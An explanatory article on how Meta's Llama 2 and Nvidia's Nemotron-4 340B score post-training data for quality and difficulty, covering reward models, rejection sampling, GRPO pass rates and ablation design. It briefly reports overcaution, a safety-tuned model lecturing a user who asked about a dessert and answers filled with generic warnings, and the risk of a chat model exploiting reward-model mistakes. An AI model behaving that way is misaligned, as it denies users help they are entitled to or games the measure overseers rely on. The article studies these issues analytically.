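# How Llama, Tülu, Nemotron and OLMo score post-training data for quality and difficulty

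## What quality and difficulty scores do in post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after pretraining to make it useful. Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" by listing more questions about capitals. Post-training teaches the model to answer the question. The training examples come from paid writers, users' prompts, collections of problems and, increasingly, other language models, and they vary widely in usefulness.

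Teams therefore score them. A quality score is a number or label for how good an answer or example is, and a difficulty score is the same for how hard a prompt is. Teams use the scores to decide what the model trains on, how often, and sometimes in what order. Most leading companies disclose little about how they do this, but Meta, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI have published enough about Llama (Meta), Nemotron (Nvidia), and Tülu and OLMo (Allen Institute) for outsiders to examine their choices.

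### The three stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Preference tuning takes a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Open recipes mostly do this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly, without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems and rewards attempts that pass a program's check or match a reference answer.

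Teams score different things at each stage. For SFT they score the prompt, the answer, or both. For preference tuning they score several answers to one prompt and use the ranking to choose a pair, which they may drop if the two scores are close. In RLVR the model writes its own answers during training, so teams score the problem, mostly by how often the model already solves it.

The balance between the stages of post-training has shifted towards reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's report on its InstructGPT models, set the early pattern, with about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for a model of human preferences, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning against that model. According to Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, RLVR entered standard recipes in 2024 and became central to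 them in 2025. In 2026 many teams train separate specialist models and merge them into one. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning took 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by the end of 2026. At that scale, training on problems that teach the model nothing wastes a lot of compute.

### Fine-tuning as a weighted loss

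Most uses of a score in SFT come down to setting weights in one formula:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is its answer, p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to that answer, and wᵢ is the example's weight. Training lowers L by raising the probability of answers with positive weight. Plain SFT sets every weight to 1.

Filtering sets the weight wᵢ to 0 for discarded examples and leaves it at 1 for the rest. Showing an example three times per pass over the data is roughly the same as giving it a weight of 3. Rejection sampling draws K answers to a prompt, scores them and keeps the best for fine-tuning, so one answer gets weight 1 and the other K − 1 get 0. Because the optimizer averages over a batch, an example's influence depends on its weight relative to the others. Discarding half the data doubles each remaining example's share of the average update, including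 the share of examples the scorer wrongly kept.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, extends the same view to the later stages. It writes the gradient of each method as a sum of log-probability gradients, each weighted by a "gradient coefficient". The coefficient is 1 for SFT. For rejection sampling on problems with known answers, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In reinforcement learning it can also be negative, which pushes an answer's probability down. Discarding bad answers removes this effect, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that without negative examples the objective has an upper bound and training stays stable.

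*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out a proof that links filtering to reinforcement learning more formally. Suppose the goal is to maximize a model's chance of answering correctly, using answers sampled from a reference model. That chance equals an average over the reference model's answers, in which an incorrect answer counts as zero and a correct one counts as u, the new model's probability p of giving that answer divided by the reference model's. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, the chance is at least a constant plus the average of log p over the correct answers. SFT on the filtered data maximizes that last term, so it maximizes a lower bound on the chance of success.

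The bound is exact when the two models agree and loosens as they diverge. This fits an experiment in *DeepSeekMath* with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. At first, rejection sampling from the model being trained worked about as well as sampling from the frozen starting model, but later it worked clearly better. Answers from the model being trained, or from a recent version of it, are called on-policy data.

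A weight of 1 in SFT also treats examples the model has mastered the same as those it can't yet solve. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points this out and proposes a weight of 1 minus the model's current chance of success. The criticism is a little overstated, because the gradient of log p itself shrinks as p nears 1. Mastered examples do little harm to the model, though they still use up training time.

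### Four kinds of scorer

A reward model gives an answer a number that predicts how people or judges would rate it. Developers usually build one by replacing the output layer of a language model with a layer that produces a single number r(x, y), and then training it on pairs. For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer y₊. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, while a gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13.

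The pairwise training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The training therefore supports using scores to choose among answers to one prompt, but it does not force scores to be comparable across prompts. An example from Lambert has five prompts with four scored answers each. Selecting the best answer per prompt keeps one answer to every prompt, while selecting the five highest scores overall keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. But adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt would put all four of its answers at the top without changing the training loss. A reward model's scores may well still carry some meaning across prompts, since one network produces them all.

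A reward model also can't be much more consistent than the people whose preferences it learns from. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When OpenAI split them into groups and left one group out of training, the reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%.

An LLM judge is a language model that is prompted to rate or compare answers, without being trained for that task. It is easy to set up, and its criteria can be changed by editing the prompt. Lambert reports that these judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, and that GPT-4, a common choice, favoured long answers and answers similar to its own.

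A trained classifier learns from single labelled examples instead of pairs. The label may be a subject, a quality grade, or "correct" or "incorrect". The classifier outputs a probability for the label. This probability is meant to have the same meaning for every prompt, so using one cutoff for the whole dataset makes more sense than it does with a pairwise reward model.

A program check needs no learned model. For mathematics, a script extracts the final answer, often from a box the model must put it in, and compares it with the reference. For code, the script runs the solution against unit tests. Such checks can still go wrong. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a checker that accepted the last number in a solution when there was no box. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers, and a strict checker removed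 this drift without lowering accuracy.

### Difficulty from the text and difficulty from attempts

A team can judge a prompt's difficulty by reading it or by having an LLM judge read it. It can also have a model attempt the problem many times and record the pass rate, which is the share of correct attempts.

Judgments of difficulty based on a problem's text have a mixed record. For school mathematics problems from a US national assessment, *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that predictions from the wording alone correlated weakly with students' results. The highest correlation was 0.36, and the same method's correlation was about zero in another grade. Asking language models directly what percentage of students would succeed also worked poorly, but having models simulate students' attempts worked better. In *QuantumBench* (2025), GPT-5 rated physics questions harder than experts did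 and spread them almost evenly over the three middle levels. The paper suggests that long descriptions and many equations may have misled it.

Programming exams give the opposite result. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.87 between an AI reviewer's difficulty ratings and students' pass rates across 79 problems. A model's attempts at a question are also not always a better guide to human difficulty than a judge's assessment. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 for the best judge, which compared questions in pairs, and 0.33 for the best signal from a model that answered them.

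All of these studies measure how hard something is for people, but post-training requires a measure of what is hard for a particular model at a particular moment. A pass rate measures this, but it requires several full attempts at every problem and becomes outdated as training changes the model. It is also noisy. With eight attempts at a problem the model solves half the time, the measured rate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. A problem with a true pass rate of 10% will show no successes in eight attempts 43% of the time, so a zero is poor evidence that a problem is beyond the model.

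### Why pass rate matters in group-based reinforcement learning

For RLVR there is a mathematical reason to care about pass rate. Many recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should expect to do on a prompt. GRPO samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and uses their average reward instead. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down, is

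Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Say G is 8 and one attempt succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1.

If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The group's rewards then contribute nothing to the update, even though the group took as long to generate as any other. Only a penalty for drifting from the starting model, if one is used, still affects the update.

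How often this happens depends on the pass rate p. If the attempts are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. These cannot both occur, so the chance of a wasted group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With G = 8 and p = 0.5, the share of wasted groups is 0.0039 + 0.0039, or about 0.8%. With p = 0.95, the second term is close to zero and the first term makes the share about 66%. The formula is symmetric, so the share is the same for a problem the model solves 5% of the time.

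| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups are wasted less often but require more attempts per problem. A dataset's average pass rate can be a misleading measure of this waste. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, the average is 0.5, but every group is wasted.

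Real pools lie in between. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a group of eight attempts at each problem. When problems were drawn at random, only 45.8% of groups contained both right and wrong attempts, and on logic puzzles the figure was 37.2%.

A common remedy is to measure pass rates before training and keep the problems between 20% and 80%, a range Lambert finds in many recipes from 2025. The cutoffs are conventions, but *DRIFT* (2026) justifies them by requiring that at least 80% of groups be mixed. At a pass rate of 20%, 83% of groups of eight are mixed. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, introduced another remedy called dynamic sampling, which generates the groups, discards the uniform ones and draws again. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that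 dynamic sampling discards exactly the share of groups that the formula predicts. This keeps the updates full, but the discarded attempts still use compute.

The problem comes from the algorithm as much as from the data. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed reference, so a correct attempt always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. Every group then produces a gradient, so a missing gradient is no longer a reason to remove very easy or very hard problems.

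Increasing the share of mixed groups does not necessarily improve training. The best evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who predicted the model's success on 24 candidate problems at each step and trained mostly on those nearest 50%. This raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the standard learning rate. But accuracy rose significantly on only two of six models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points, and these were not the settings that gained the most mixed groups. Accuracy improved mainly where the model was failing more than half of the candidates, so selecting problems near 50% moved training towards easier ones. Five of six tests planned in advance were consistent with this explanation.

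The formula gives the probability that a group yields a gradient, but a team has to run the comparison to learn how much that gradient helps the finished model.

### What an ablation has to hold fixed

An ablation isolates the effect of one choice by comparing training runs that differ only in that choice. The obvious test of a scoring method, comparing a run on the filtered data with a run on all the data, changes several things at once.

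Filtering also changes the amount of data, which complicates comparisons between filtered and unfiltered runs. If a filter keeps a quarter of the examples and both runs make two passes, the filtered run takes a quarter of the steps. If both take the same number of steps, the filtered run sees each example four times as often. Comparing the filtered data with a random subset of the same size avoids this problem. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that popular ways of selecting SFT data often failed to beat random selection consistently. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) then tested selection on the pools behind Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, with up to 6 million examples. Many methods performed poorly as the pools grew, but one that compares examples by a model's internal representations of them beat random selection by two points on average.

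Filtering by difficulty also changes the mix of subjects. If a pool is half mathematics and half conversation, and the filter keeps 60% of the mathematics and 20% of the conversation, the filtered set is three-quarters mathematics. A model trained on it might then score better on a mathematics benchmark only because of the larger share of mathematics. A random subset of the whole pool would still be about half mathematics, so the control has to be sampled to match the filtered set's share of each subject.

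Compute comparisons should include the compute used for scoring. Diddee and Ippolito found that selection can take more compute than fine-tuning on the full dataset. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, dynamic sampling scored 1.8 points below ordinary GRPO when discarded groups counted towards the budget. Their method of choosing problems with a success rate near 50% still led at equal training time, but its lead shrank to 1.0 and 0.5 points on the two models where it helped. The method mostly sped up early learning. On one model, its lead fell from 1.9 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5 when both runs trained twice as long. Doubling the baseline's learning rate also closed the gap, which shows that an untuned baseline can make a score look useful.

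Benchmark scores also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. Some of this seed noise arises in testing. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that many reports use, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by over 3 points. Averaging many attempts per problem removes most of the testing noise, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, which can be larger than the error bar people usually quote. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one recipe with new seeds and found that training noise was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points implied by its 1,000-question benchmark.

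If evaluation scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a 1-point gain can't be distinguished from noise. Eight runs on each side reduce that standard deviation to 0.5. Lambert advises teams to train a final model with several seeds and keep the best, which is sensible for a release. But comparing the best runs is a biased test of a scoring method if one side had more tries, because the best of five runs scores, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations above a typical run.

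## Llama 2: a reward model chooses the best of several answers

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, with chat versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. People chose the first fine-tuning data, and a reward model chose the data for later rounds. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes both steps at length but gives figures for only some of its claims.

### Fine-tuning data chosen by people

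Meta started with public instruction datasets and found that many lacked diversity and quality, particularly for dialogue. It set aside millions of these examples and paid vendors to write new ones, stopping at 27,540. At this stage, reviewers scored quality by approving or rejecting each example. They approved an example if it fitted the conversation so far, followed the prompt's instructions, had no language errors and broke no content rules. They could fix small faults themselves, but they rejected anything that needed major changes. The annotators had passed four tests, one of which required them to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions about the quality of answers.

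Touvron and colleagues write that results "notably improved" after the switch to vendor data, but they give no benchmark scores, human ratings or description of the models they compared. Even a large measured gain would be hard to interpret, because the switch changed the number of examples, their source and their style at the same time. Training on a random 27,540 of the discarded examples would at least have separated the effect of dataset size from the effects of source and style. They also report, again without figures, that data from different vendors led to "markedly different" models.

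In *Llama 2*, an Interconnects newsletter post published on the day of the release, Lambert noted that Meta did not explain how it identified strong data. Lambert suspected a lot of manual labor, and the review process in the paper's appendix fits that guess.

Meta also checked 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with answers sampled from the fine-tuned model, and found the model's answers "often competitive" with the human ones. It then moved its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. The check was thin evidence for such a large decision. Meta gives no win rate and doesn't say whether the reviewers knew which answers came from the model. With 180 examples, a win rate near 50% would have had a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. But the check only had to show that paying people to write more answers was no longer clearly worth the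 money, and a rough result may be enough for that.

### Two reward models and four levels of preference

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and had to pick one. Meta sampled the answers from two variants of the model at different temperatures (temperature sets how random the sampling is), which made the answers more diverse. The annotator also marked the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

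Meta used human comparisons of answers to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model might score answers poorly when the two goals conflict. For example, an answer explaining how organizers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they scored. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts.

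The usual pairwise loss uses only the direction of a preference. To use its strength as well, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap between the two scores:

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) − m)

Meta tried two sets of margins. The large set was 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest preference to the weakest, and the small set was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, a score gap of 2 gives a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.13 without a margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

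The table shows how often each reward model preferred the same answer as the annotator, in percent, on comparisons held out from training. The first four rows cover helpfulness and the last covers safety.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, no margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Helpfulness, small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
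| Helpfulness, large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Final helpfulness model | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Final safety model | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |

The margin raised average accuracy by about half a point. The largest gain was 1.6 points, from the large margin on clear preferences. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch. If all 14 batches count towards the average, its standard error is about 0.4 points. The differences between variants are more reliable than that because Meta tested every variant on the same comparisons, but it reports only one result per variant, so we don't know how much the results vary between random seeds. The margin also split the scores into a high cluster and a low one. This doesn't matter when a team only picks the top answer, but Touvron and colleagues warn that it could disturb reinforcement learning, which uses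 the size of the score.

Later work has given the margin little support. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models at Nvidia on about 6,800 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, with the margin loss doing better on safety and worse on reasoning and the harder chat comparisons. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so that clear preferences counted for more, raised the score to 92.7. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for its next models because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

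In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that the margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are based only on intuition. Their method learns from the data how large a score gap corresponds to each level of preference. Across three base models and two datasets, its best version beat hand-set margins in five of six comparisons on RewardBench and tied in the sixth. On RM-Bench, it won four and lost two. Their main comparison doesn't include a loss without margins, so it doesn't show whether hand-set margins are better than none.

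### What 54.7% accuracy means for picking the best answer

On near-ties, the helpfulness model was only slightly more accurate than chance. This weakness affects rejection sampling, where the reward model chooses among answers that one model gave to one prompt, because such answers are often close in quality. The share of near-ties in Meta's comparisons also rose sharply over successive batches, because better models produced pairs of similarly good answers.

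Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for the final model. They don't test this, but a simple calculation supports part of it. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, and the reward score has correlation ρ with quality. The scorer then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and the top-scored of K answers is better than the average answer by ρ × e(K) standard deviations, where e(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. For K = 10, e(K) is 1.54.

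The helpfulness model's average accuracy of 63.2% corresponds to ρ = 0.40 and a gain of 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for a perfect scorer. If the ten answers are as hard to separate as Meta's near-ties, accuracy would be 54.7%, which gives ρ = 0.15 and a gain of 0.23 standard deviations. The standard deviation would also be small because the answers are so alike. The chosen answer would usually not be the best of the ten, but it would be nearly as good. Selection helps mainly on prompts where some answers are clearly bad.

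These estimates assume that the annotators' choices are correct. But annotators also agree with each other less on close pairs, so the reward model may judge quality somewhat better than its accuracy suggests.

### The rejection-sampling loop

Meta trained five successive chat models with human feedback, which it called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Each round of rejection sampling went as follows:

1. Annotators compared answers from recent chat models, and Meta trained new reward models on the enlarged data.
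2. The most recent 70-billion-parameter chat model wrote K answers to each prompt.
3. The best reward model available at the time scored the answers, and Meta kept the top one for each prompt.
4. Meta fine-tuned on the kept answers, much as in SFT.

The loop needed fresh comparisons because the chat model, as it changed, produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, and the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. After that, it further trained the rejection-sampled model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that repeatedly updates the model on its own scored answers.

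Meta does not give K. Lambert observes that the literature in general documents the practical details of rejection sampling poorly, including which prompts and which reward model to use. Later researchers often kept the loop but changed how answers are scored. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a version in which the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model trains on the correct ones.

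Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for selection. The smaller chat models trained on the selected answers, so their data was not on-policy. This avoids sampling from each smaller model and gives it better answers than it could write. But the best answer from a large model may not be the best one for a small model to imitate, and Meta left that question to future work.

To estimate how much choosing the best answer could help, Meta sampled up to 100 answers per prompt and plotted the highest and median rewards against the number of samples. The median stayed flat while the highest reward kept rising. Touvron and colleagues interpret the gap between them as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer.

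That overstates the gain, because the reward model both picks the best answer and measures its lead. Random scores would produce the same rising curve, since the maximum of more random draws tends to be higher. Under the bell-curve assumption above, the real gain is only ρ times the gap. The curve also flattens. Going from 10 samples to 100 raises e(K) from 1.54 to 2.51, so ten times the compute gives about 63% more gain.

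The best sampling temperature changed as training went on, so Meta concluded that teams have to readjust it between rounds. A higher temperature gives more varied answers, which raises the chance of an excellent one but also produces more bad ones. For a chat model that had been through RLHF, the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3.

A further experiment suggests that raising the temperature helps more on some prompts than others. Meta sampled 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts at a range of temperatures. After RLHF, answers to the creative prompts still varied more at higher temperatures, but the model increasingly gave the same answer to factual prompts. Rejection sampling then has few different answers to choose from, and drawing more samples may not help if the repeated answer is wrong.

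### The regression in V3

Up to V3, Meta selected answers only from the previous version's samples, so V3 trained on the best answers from V2. The models improved overall, but Meta found by reading outputs that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

This probably happened because the loop could select only from the latest model's answers. If V2 rarely rhymed well, there were few good rhymes to choose from, and V3 had even less chance to learn them. A reward model can't restore a skill that is missing from all K answers. Llama 2's reward model may also have given rhyme too little weight to select the good rhymes that did appear. Touvron and colleagues describe the problem as forgetting and leave its causes to future research.

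From then on, Meta added the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds to the pool. Touvron and colleagues report "considerable enhancements in performance" and write that the change dealt with the problem, but they acknowledge that they present no figures. The fix is plausible, since training on old samples can restore skills that the latest model has lost. It also changed the amount and variety of the training data, and Meta does not separate these effects.

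### Where the safety score decided

The safety model's main cutoff, a score of 0.15, was used in the PPO stage. Meta tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers, and PPO always used the safety score as the reward on these. On all other prompts, it used the safety score if that was below 0.15 and the helpfulness score otherwise.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers this cutoff flagged were unsafe (precision), but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers (recall). The tags make up for some of these misses, because on tagged prompts the safety score applies whatever its value. An unsafe answer that the cutoff missed on an untagged prompt could still earn a high reward for being helpful.

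The precision is also likely to be lower in ordinary use. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, and in another 18% one was, so about 44% of the answers were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the cutoff wrongly flagged about 5% of safe answers. At that error rate, if only 1% of answers to everyday prompts were unsafe, roughly nine in ten flagged answers would be safe. Safe answers to harmless prompts probably score higher than safe answers to hostile ones, so fewer of them would be wrongly flagged. Meta gives the precision and recall for 0.15 but compares no other cutoffs, so it doesn't show why 0.15 is the right choice.

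Meta also used the safety model to filter fine-tuning data. In context distillation, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, had Llama 2 answer, and then fine-tuned it on the prompt and answer without the instruction. This improved poor answers, but it often made good ones vaguer and filled them with generic warnings. Meta therefore kept the new answer only if the safety model scored it above the one Llama 2 gave without the instruction.

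A safety score doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful, though. In one example from Meta's separate experiment on the amount of safety data, a user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. A model trained without safety data wrongly described a spicy Thai dish and got a safety score of 0.53. A model trained on all the safety data lectured the user about sexual activity with a pan and got 0.92. A filter based only on this score would rank the lecture higher. Meta reduced this problem by using context distillation only on hostile prompts, but it doesn't report testing a minimum helpfulness score as well.

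### Judging the model by the reward that trained it

In each round, Meta first compared candidate models by their scores from the latest reward model, because this was cheap and fast. People then rated only the major versions. The reward model therefore helped choose both the training data and the model. A chat model that learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would have looked like an improvement at both steps. Touvron and colleagues recognize this risk and cite Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

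Llama 2 first checked whether reward scores could be compared across prompts, which pairwise training does not guarantee. Three annotators rated each answer in a test set on a seven-point scale, and the average reward rose with the rating. This supports using average scores to track progress, although answers with the same rating still varied widely in reward. The check doesn't rule out later models exploiting flaws in the reward model.

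Meta checked its reward models' scores against those of a second reward model, trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence. It gives no figures for this check either. The models were not fully independent, because Meta had trained its own partly on public data.

Meta also used GPT-4, a more independent judge than its own reward models, to compare Llama 2's answers with ChatGPT's in random order. The final model had a win rate of more than 60%, which was a smaller lead than the reward models showed, as Meta had expected. However, GPT-4's choices matched those of Meta's annotators on only 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons, so it was a weak substitute for them.

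Human raters gave Llama 2 a smaller lead. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Its win rate excluding ties was about 53%. The human and GPT-4 tests used different prompts, so the gap between them isn't a clean measure of bias, but Llama 2's lead shrank as the judge became less connected to its training. In the human test, Llama 2's wins rose from 36% to 44% when Meta removed the system prompt it had given ChatGPT. The human test included no coding or reasoning prompts.

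These checks make it unlikely that the gains existed only in the reward model's scores, but they do not measure how much the selection step contributed. To measure that, Meta would have needed to train one model on the top-scored of K answers and another on a randomly chosen one, then have people compare the two models. Meta reports no such ablation, and outsiders could not easily run it because Meta released neither the reward models nor the preference data.

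### No difficulty score

Meta reports no difficulty score for individual prompts. The closest thing to one is a curriculum for the annotators, who wrote fairly simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. To check whether this had worked, Meta sampled answers to prompts from each batch and plotted the maximum and median rewards. Both fell from batch to batch, and Meta infers that the later prompts were harder on average.

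The later prompts may well have been harder, but a lower reward can have other causes. The subjects may have changed, and the conversations got longer, from an average of 547 tokens per example in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Reward scores may also not be comparable between different kinds of prompt. Meta used the curves to describe its batches and does not report using them to select or weight individual prompts.

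## Nemotron-4 340B: a released reward model filters synthetic data

Nvidia released three Nemotron-4 340B models in June 2024: a base model, a chat model, and the reward model that had scored the chat model's training data. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), language models wrote over 98% of the data for SFT and preference tuning, and people supplied only about 20,000 examples. Meta's reviewers had approved or rejected Llama 2's SFT examples one at a time, but Nvidia fine-tuned on about a million examples, so it needed an automatic way to reject bad ones.

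Nvidia also needed a scorer it could use commercially. Many researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, but several model providers' terms forbid using their models' outputs to develop competing models. Nvidia therefore trained its own reward model on human ratings.

### What the reward model learned from

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes these ratings. The dataset has 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, with two answers to each. Annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most. If these still differed by more than 2 points for either answer, they dropped the prompt.

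Annotators' agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the guidelines were clarified and unreliable annotators removed, and to 0.79 after the final filtering. The last rise is partly automatic, since the filter removed disagreements. The filter makes the labels cleaner but leaves the reward model with fewer prompts on which reasonable people differ.

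"Complexity" here rates the language of the answer, from 0 (a child could follow it) to 4 (it reads like the work of a specialist). A one-word answer to a hard puzzle could therefore get a 0. Wang and colleagues scored the difficulty of prompts separately, using an older Nvidia model to rate each prompt from 1 to 5 by its number of instructions and constraints. They sampled equally from each level, except that they gave the top level double weight. They used this score only to choose prompts for the dataset, and they report no test of whether it helped.

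Nvidia's reward model predicts all five ratings instead of a single number, and Nvidia trained it to minimize the squared error. The model card for Nvidia's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* recommends these weights for a single score:

score = 0.30 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

One example in the annotators' guidelines is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" has ratings of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, and a full sentence with the same content has 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. Applied to these human ratings, the formula gives "No" a score of 6.00 and the sentence 5.51.

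Wang and colleagues found the weights by a search, apparently for the best accuracy on RewardBench. The model's 92.0% there, the highest at the time, may therefore slightly overstate its accuracy, though five weights can't fit much of the noise in 2,985 comparisons. The weights also favour technical language. Raising complexity from 0 to 4 adds 1.88 points, while lowering both helpfulness and correctness by one level subtracts only 1.04. This may matter little when comparing answers to the same prompt, because they often use similar language, but a single cutoff for all prompts could favour specialist subjects.

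### One dialogue through the pipeline

To produce prompts such as "What is machine learning?", Nvidia asked Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B for broad topics and then for subtopics. Together with topics that people had collected, these totaled about 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions about each topic, then rewrote them with more detail because the first versions were very short. Nvidia reports no quality or difficulty scores for individual synthetic prompts.

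A chat model then answered the question, played the user to ask a follow-up, and continued until the dialogue had three turns. Nvidia gave the simulated user a personality and deleted polite phrases such as "Thank you for". The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so it produced only one candidate answer to each question. Nvidia discarded dialogues that the reward model scored below a "predetermined threshold".

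Nvidia doesn't publish that threshold or the share of dialogues it removed. It also doesn't say whether it used the weighted score or a single attribute such as helpfulness, or how it combined the scores of the three turns.

| Data | Basis for filtering | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 ratings | Spread of helpfulness ratings | Published: at most 2 points |
| Code examples for SFT | An LLM's assessment of correctness and quality | Not published; about 800,000 examples remained |
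| Synthetic dialogues for SFT | Reward model score | Not published |
| Chosen answers for DPO | Reward model score, where no reference answer existed | Not published; 160,000 pairs remained |
| Chosen answers for the final preference stage | Reward model score | Not published, but looser than for DPO; 300,000 pairs remained |

Nvidia kept separate prompts for preference tuning and usually collected answers to each from several intermediate models. It also built harder preference pairs by sampling its best model several times. If a prompt had a reference answer, or an instruction that a program could check, a correct answer became the chosen one and an incorrect answer the rejected one. Most prompts had neither, so an LLM judge or the reward model ranked the answers.

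Nvidia repeated the process as its models improved. Mixtral generated the first round of data, and the chat model that Nvidia trained on that data generated the second. The chat model was already better than Mixtral, so training on Mixtral's data hadn't limited it to Mixtral's quality.

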